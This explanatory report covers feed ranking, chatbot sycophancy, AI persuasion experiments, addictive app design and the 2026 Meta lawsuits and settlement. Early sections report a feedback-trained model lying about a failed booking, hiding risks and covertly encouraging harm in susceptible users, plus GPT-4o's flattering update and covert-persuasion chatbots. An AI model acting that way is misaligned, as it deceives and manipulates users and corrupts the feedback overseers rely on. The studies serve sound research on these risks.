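Chatbot providers also collect feedback from users, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters) to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. The experiment is two years old and its models are far behind current ones, but it is still an unusually direct test of the incentive to win users' approval.

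In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. That case comes closest to changing what people want. The result depends on a reward that the researchers admit is unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience after the harmful choice and then gave higher ratings.

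The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. The researchers made only 2 percent of users susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why 2 percent is enough. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary users and 40 percent of susceptible users approve of good advice, while 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement.

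| Behaviour | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 40% = 79.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Good advice for ordinary users, encouragement for susceptible ones | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

Targeting the susceptible users gives the highest score. The provider would see approval rise by one percentage point, which looks like a modest improvement.

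The obvious fixes only partly worked. The researchers mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about its failures but started trying to talk users out of the trip.

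Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and it is unknown how many real users are susceptible. They got similar results with another family of models, up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour was not specific to Llama.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case came the following year, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

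OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

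OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it relied on the positive results and launched the model. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

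OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. These changes are sensible because the A/B test had measured the same approval that caused the problem.

The episode is good evidence that a provider can release a flattering model by accident and that users' approval won't reveal the mistake. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT changed what anybody wanted. A flattering model mostly adapts to the user, although repeated agreement could make a passing view firmer. Separate experiments have tested whether chatbots change people's opinions.

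### What researchers measured in 2026

Later research complicates the idea that chatbots become sycophantic because of human feedback. Many researchers had blamed preference training, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

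In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three ways in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, in which the models learned from ordinary text and from example answers that developers had selected.

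In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied people's preferences between more and less agreeable answers. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. The gap was slightly negative in a dataset that sampled people from five countries to study diverse values.

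Both results are about stored comparisons. Neither covers a provider that keeps retraining on live ratings from its own users, so they don't show that the signal OpenAI added was harmless.

Personal data had a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation tended to do the same even when it came from a different person, so the models were not simply using accurate knowledge of the user. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy also depends on cues such as distress or a wish for validation. Ordinary tests with neutral questions leave these cues out, so they may miss some sycophancy.

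Providers also have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the systems that gave them. Yang and colleagues add that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers, who choose the training data and benefit from the extra engagement.

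### Telling manipulation from an acquired taste

Item B could be opera or a gambling game. A listener who is bored by a first opera and later loves it clicks rarely at first and often later, and so does a player who gets hooked on the game. A system that counts only clicks can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can an analyst who has only the click log.

A system can change its users without manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what students know and believe. People also ask for such influence, for instance when they want a feed to interest them in mathematics.

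The comparison with random recommendations has a similar weakness. A good music teacher would move a student's taste much further from the "natural" path than a random playlist would, so a penalty for such shifts would count against the teacher. Random recommendations are not neutral either, because they depend on what the provider stocks. Carroll and colleagues accept that choosing any baseline involves judging which changes are good.

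One proposal is to ask users about their meta-preferences, meaning what they would like to want or do. Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking only afterwards is not enough, because the change may have produced the approval. For example, if a chatbot has made someone more certain of a false belief, they will probably be pleased to be certain.

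Users' accounts of flattery are mixed. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5 percent of the discussions of ChatGPT raised serious concerns, such as the chatbot validating harmful thoughts. Other users welcomed the support, and some connected it with established ideas in psychotherapy. A lonely person who knows that a chatbot tends to agree but still wants its encouragement is in a different position from someone who mistakes its praise for an independent opinion.

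Disclosure is therefore probably the most useful test. A provider could tell a random group of users what the system is maximising and how it has changed what they see, and let them switch that influence off. Users should mostly keep an acquired taste after the explanation, as someone who loves opera would still love it after learning that a friend had planned it, whereas a hidden influence should weaken somewhat. The test isn't perfect, because a person with a gambling habit may understand the game's design and still be unable to stop. It would also need the provider to cooperate, and the provider might lose engagement if users switched the influence off.

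## How far do feeds and chatbots change opinions and feelings?

In experiments on real people, feeds have usually had little or no measurable effect on opinions and feelings. Chatbots that openly argue a case change opinions much more, but few people have such conversations unless a researcher pays them to.

Researchers often report these effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ on a given scale. If someone is in the middle of 100 people ranked by opinion, an effect of 0.1 SD moves them past about four others.

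### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread between friends online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list, then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random.

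People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, which was about as small. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to move someone past even one person in 100.

The researchers argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's size, where the smallest, 0.001 standard deviations, would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That argument is stronger for votes than for moods, because a few hundred votes can decide a close election. A million people who each write one fewer cheerful word are not obviously worse off, unless some of them reacted much more strongly than average.

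Counting words is also a poor way to measure feelings, because someone whose friends are all complaining may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote, which fell by 3.3 percent when Facebook hid positive posts. That result was probably more useful to the company, which was also testing whether emotional posts are more engaging.

Facebook treated participants' acceptance of its general data policy as consent and did not ask them separately. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that this may not have met the usual standards for informed consent, although Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow them. The later experiments described here used volunteers, which is fairer, but people who know they are in a study may behave differently.

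### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on larger experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. For three months, some of them got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the ranked one.

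People with the chronological feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. They also spent much less time on both platforms. But the feed did not measurably change their political knowledge, political attitudes or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters).

Two companion studies had similar results. In one, removing reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds greatly reduced the political news they saw but did not change their attitudes, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The other, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, concluded that sources that share a user's politics are common on Facebook but not polarising.

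Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for emergency changes that Meta made to the ranked feed during their experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. According to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works, Meta introduced 63 of these "break glass" changes from about the start of November 2020. The control group was therefore using a version of the ranked feed with unusually little misinformation, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

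This is a strong objection to the findings about exposure but a weaker one to the findings about attitudes, because the two groups still saw very different feeds and ended up with similar opinions. The normal ranked feed might still have had effects that the emergency version did not. The study also tested only what happens when people stop using a ranked feed after years of using one.

### Ranking hostile posts up or down

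Studies of particular posts have found clearer effects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 806 users of Twitter (now X). In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

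The tweets ranked by engagement expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. They also made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17 SD. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but said they valued the political ones less than those in the chronological set.

Ranking by what users say they want has a drawback too. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets that way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Favouring the less hostile tweet when users valued two tweets equally greatly reduced this problem.

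Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to single tweets right after they read them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a week of exposure in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). In the summer of 2024, a language model identified posts on American volunteers' X feeds that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and a browser extension re-ranked the feeds. Some participants saw 91 percent fewer of these posts than their control group, and others saw 23 percent more. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

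Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. While people were scrolling, their anger also fell or rose by about 5 points out of 100, but the researchers found no emotional effect after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the two-degree change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study can't show how long the effect persisted, even though the comparison makes it sound lasting. The study does show that a feed's content can affect how people feel about their political opponents. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

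Re-ranking had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The sample was too small to rule out a loss of 1 or 2 percent, which would matter to a large platform, so the result doesn't show that a provider could demote hostile posts without losing engagement.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta studies took people off a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both taking people off a ranked feed and moving them onto one, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study.

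Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

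This is probably because people keep following the accounts that the ranking introduces them to. X's ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20 percent more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts 3 percent more often. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the ranking could have influenced people's opinions years before the 2020 studies, even though those studies found no effect from removing it.

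That is plausible but unproven. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. Most of the evidence that people stayed on their assigned feed is also self-reported. X has since rebuilt its ranking around a language model, so the direction and size of the effect may have changed.

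### Chatbots that argue openly

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond to a person's own objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

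| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

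The debaters included four world champions and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

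In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

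Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. But in all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government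 to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them afterwards had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a vote on a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points).

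The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday subjects such as work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but only a third of the covert group had come across it after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everybody's home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had come across basic income, and it had come up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

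The rarity of covert argument explains only part of the result, because Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved even the people it reached by only 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention in a chat about something else is probably too brief to change many minds. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

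The covert approach also had a commercial drawback, because participants in that group were less willing to keep using the chatbot. They were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. A chatbot that argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but more of them would notice that it was trying to.

A determined company could do more than these researchers did, by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, and by continuing for years. But the experiment probably overstates the danger in another way, because most people have weaker opinions on basic income than on abortion or immigration.

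### From one conversation to a whole population

The ability to persuade, actual use and the effect on a population are three different things. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people must first receive a message and then accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests adding how long the effect lasts. Roughly,

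$$\text{population effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached} \times \text{share of the effect that lasts}$$

Suppose a million people are about to vote on a basic income, and 2 percent of them have one openly persuasive conversation about it. A 21-point shift among those 20,000 people changes 4,200 votes, or 0.42 percent of the total. If the conversations take place months before the vote and only 14 percent of the effect lasts, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up of AI conversations, the number falls to about 590.

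Now suppose that all million voters use a chatbot with covert instructions. If the 1-point estimate is right, the chatbot changes 10,000 votes. This method is far weaker per person but has the larger total effect because it reaches everybody. However, the estimate is so uncertain that the true number could be zero or more than 30,000. The example also assumes that one company supplies every voter's chatbot and makes them all argue for the same side.

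The risk is currently limited because people rarely use chatbots for advice on voting. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares could grow as people use chatbots for more things, and chatbots' existing ability to persuade would then matter more.

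### What a small average can hide

An average change of 0.034 SD could mean that everybody moved a little. It could also mean that 2 percent of people moved by 1.7 SD, enough to take someone from the middle of the range almost to one end, while the other 98 percent did not move at all. No evidence suggests that this happened in the covert experiment, but the average alone can't rule it out. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot, which learned to encourage only its most susceptible users, would have produced this kind of pattern.

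Experiments large enough to measure an average effect are often too small to measure effects in subgroups. The standard error of the covert effect was 0.018 SD. In a subgroup of 2 percent of participants, it would be about seven times as large, or 0.13 SD. An effect of 0.2 SD in that subgroup, more than half the effect of the open conversation, would be hard to distinguish from chance even if the researchers knew which people to look at.

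The evidence on whether some groups shift more than others is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift on X while Democrats barely moved, but they caution that their sample was too small for a reliable test. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between parties or other groups. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

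Experiments on individual users can also miss how a ranking system affects what politicians and publishers post. If they change their posts to suit the ranking, as may have happened after Facebook's 2018 reweighting, both the treatment and control groups see the changed posts. The two groups can then look the same even if everybody has become angrier. Milli and colleagues list this as a limit of their own study, because the chronological tweets in their comparison also came from people who had learned what the ranking rewards.

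A feed can shrink a publisher's audience without changing any reader's opinion. Posts by news organisations made up about 27 percent of the chronological feed on X but only 11 percent of the ranked one. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news also became less visible on Facebook. A newsroom that depends on this traffic may have to cut staff or change what it covers, which would affect even readers who use neither service.

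### Do firms modify behaviour at scale?

The best-known claim that digital services steer their users comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff argues that technology firms collect far more data than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell those predictions to advertisers. In her account, the firms gradually move from observing people to steering them, because influencing behaviour is the most reliable way to make a prediction come true. Her examples include the emotional contagion study and Pokémon Go, whose maker charged businesses for bringing players to their premises.

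The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the firms' sales talk too seriously. The firms have an incentive to tell advertisers they can control minds. He thinks much of their apparent power comes from finding people who are already interested, from deceiving them, and from monopolies that let a firm decide what people find.

It is easy to mistake finding customers for persuading them. Suppose 5 percent of people who search for fridges buy one that month, compared with 0.1 percent of the general public. A firm that shows fridge ads only to the searchers can say that people who saw its ads were fifty times as likely to buy as the general public, even if the ads persuaded nobody. Only a controlled experiment that withholds the ads from some searchers would show whether the ads made a difference.

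Most of the evidence on political opinion supports Doctorow. Facebook's experiment on emotions found tiny effects, the 2020 studies found no change in attitudes, and eight weeks of covert argument had very little effect. The main exception is the experiment on X, which shows that a feed can shift some people's views on current events. It does not show that anybody at X intended this or could do it on demand.

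Chatbots that persuade people openly are a problem for Doctorow's view, which predates them. In controlled experiments, an AI raised three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, so its ability to persuade is more than sales talk. It also differs from what Zuboff described, because it argued openly and did not need years of personal data.

Zuboff's thesis, however, is mainly about behaviour, and most of these experiments measured opinions. Effects on behaviour within the platforms were often clearer, where the experiments measured them. Chronological feeds did not change Facebook and Instagram users' politics, but they substantially reduced the time users spent on the platforms. X's ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it. Providers constantly test their feeds for effects like these, but few have a commercial reason to optimise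 users' views on policies such as basic income.

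## Are feeds designed so that people use them more than they want to?

Many people use feeds more than they would like, and providers design them in ways that make it harder to stop. In a large field experiment, economists estimated that a lack of self-control accounted for about a third of the time people spent on social media. In a second experiment, many students who used TikTok and Instagram were willing to pay to have everyone on their campus, themselves included, stop using them. Researchers know much less about the effect of each design feature.

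### Four features and the time they add

The time someone spends on a service each day is the number of visits multiplied by their average length. Endless scrolling and autoplay mainly make visits longer, while notifications and like counts mainly make them more frequent.

With endless scrolling, new posts load before the user reaches the bottom, so they never reach the end of a page and have to decide whether to go on. With autoplay, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. A small change in the chance of stopping can add a lot of time. A viewer who has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each video will watch five on average. If autoplay reduces that chance to 10 percent, the average rises to ten.

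Notifications bring people back to the feed when they are doing something else. A visible count of likes gives users a reason to return and check it after they post, and lets them compare their counts with other people's.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish simply engaging features from addictive ones. People choosing in advance would want more of an engaging feature but would rather do without an addictive one, even though they use it in the moment. Both kinds increase the time people spend, and the economists say courts and lawmakers need more research on how to tell them apart.

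### Separating habit from self-control

In economics, addiction combines habit formation, where using something today increases the desire to use it later, with a self-control problem, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation alone can be harmless, as with someone who practises the piano every evening.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the two separately. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

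To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments ended, it still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. If the apps were not habit-forming, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

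To measure self-control, they let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override it. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78 percent of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for such limits. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

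The estimate of a third comes from combining these results in a model. Each minute that people cut while they were being paid led to a cut of about 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks and 0.21 in the three after that. If a permanent cut of 22 minutes had the same after-effects, it would grow to

$$22 \times (1 + 0.34 + 0.21) \approx 34 \text{ minutes a day}$$

This rough sum leaves out effects that came after the measurements ended. The researchers' model includes them, and it predicts that people without self-control problems would spend 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day on these apps.

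The 22 minutes was measured, but the 48 minutes is an extrapolation. If habit amplified the limits' effect that much, that effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it declined slightly. Allcott and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants lost some motivation. The model also assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem, which probably makes its estimate too low. The problem therefore seems to account for at least a sixth of these participants' use, and perhaps a third or more.

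The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and nobody was under 18. The surveys guided them through setting limits, so offering the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short videos.

The average covers large differences between participants. According to the model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In the opening survey, about 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones.

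Using social media less improved well-being only modestly. The payments raised an overall well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. In a 2025 study cited in Allcott and colleagues' brief, giving up Facebook or Instagram for five weeks improved a related index by about 0.05.

Researchers have recently looked at how to make limits more effective. Limits set with Apple's and Google's built-in tools are easy to ignore because users can override them at once. Allcott and colleagues are studying delays of two, five or 20 minutes, in the hope that the temptation fades while the user waits. *Can't Stop* (2026) examines how context and personal traits affect how well gradual interventions work against endless scrolling on short-video services.

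People can overuse a service and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. But researchers who estimate this value usually assume that everyone else stays on the platform.

### Using an app and wishing it away

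Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues dropped that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Their summary of the results, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they knew that the researchers would later make some of them a random offer, which would go ahead only if their answers implied that they would accept it.

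| Value that current users placed on four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed to leave if other participants were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who placed a negative value on the platform in that last case | 60% | 46% |

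Ordinary demand measures what a product is worth to one person while everybody else's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a student's well-being would be 10 if nobody used Instagram, 7 if everybody did, and 4 if everybody except her did. She would gain 3 points if Instagram vanished, but lose 3 if only she quit. Because she would need compensation to quit on her own, Instagram appears to benefit her. Her choice to use it shows only that she prefers 7 to 4, because no individual can choose 10.

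Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each new user makes life a little worse for those who stay out, which is a kind of externality. Students who did not use the platforms were more likely than users to want them gone, and 83 percent of those without TikTok would have paid something for a shutdown on campus. Among users who wanted a shutdown, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. For comparison, the researchers also asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5 percent of students would have preferred a world without it.

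The exact shares are uncertain. When asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60 percent who placed a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, the direct question produced the higher share, 57 percent compared with 46. A month's break on one campus is also different from a permanent end to the app, and students may not represent other users. But both methods show much more regret about these platforms than about Maps.

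A student in this trap may have perfect self-control, but if she alone limited her time, she would miss out. She needs other people to leave too. In an American campaign called Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, but the pledge takes effect only once at least ten families in the same school year have signed.

### The verdicts of March 2026

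Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of deliberately making their products addictive. New Mexico won a jury verdict against Meta on 24 March 2026, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable the next day, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. According to Allcott and colleagues, the Los Angeles case was the first about social media addiction to reach trial. The jury found the companies negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman known in court as K.G.M.

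On 9 June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

A larger trial, brought against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. The states argued that Meta kept promoting its products to children even though its own research showed harm. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) summarises the states' case that Meta designed Instagram's features to addict children, documented the resulting harm internally and failed to warn parents. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at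 the expense of their well-being.

A company can know that Instagram makes some teenagers unhappy about their bodies without having designed it to be hard to stop using. Béjar's testimony is more direct evidence about the design, but a focus on time spent does not by itself show that users regretted that time.

Meta replied that it had long worked to support teenagers and their parents. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety in court. Since 2021 Meta has added separate teen accounts with stricter privacy and messaging settings, which some child-safety experts and former employees dismiss as cosmetic. Google responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

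### The $17 billion settlement

On 26 August, eight days into the Oakland trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, News From The States reported.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) and the Georgia announcement set out the settlement's main terms for users under 18. Some of these terms become stricter if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept similar ones.

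| Term | Under the settlement | If the rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours for Instagram and Facebook combined | One hour on each platform |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the daily limit | Five years | Ten years |

Georgia calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but according to California's summary, it is a default that a parent can lift. Meta must also interrupt children after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes, which restores some of the stopping points that endless scrolling removes. It must block notifications by default overnight and during school hours. It may not show minors how many likes or reactions a post has, and it must offer them a feed that is not personalised. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and whether the measures work.

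The second task may be difficult. If every teenager gets the new limits at about the same time, the auditor will have no control group. Teenagers who reach the limit can also switch to TikTok.

Lecher (2026) reports in *Meta to pay $17 billion* that Meta is certain to pay more than $12 billion. Ortutay and Chan report that the other 30 percent or so depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and together paying an equal amount. Even the full $17 billion, spread over ten years, comes to less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The time limits may matter more to the company than the money, particularly if teenagers spend that time on competitors' services instead. That risk also gives Meta a commercial reason to urge its rivals to adopt the same rules, as it has done.

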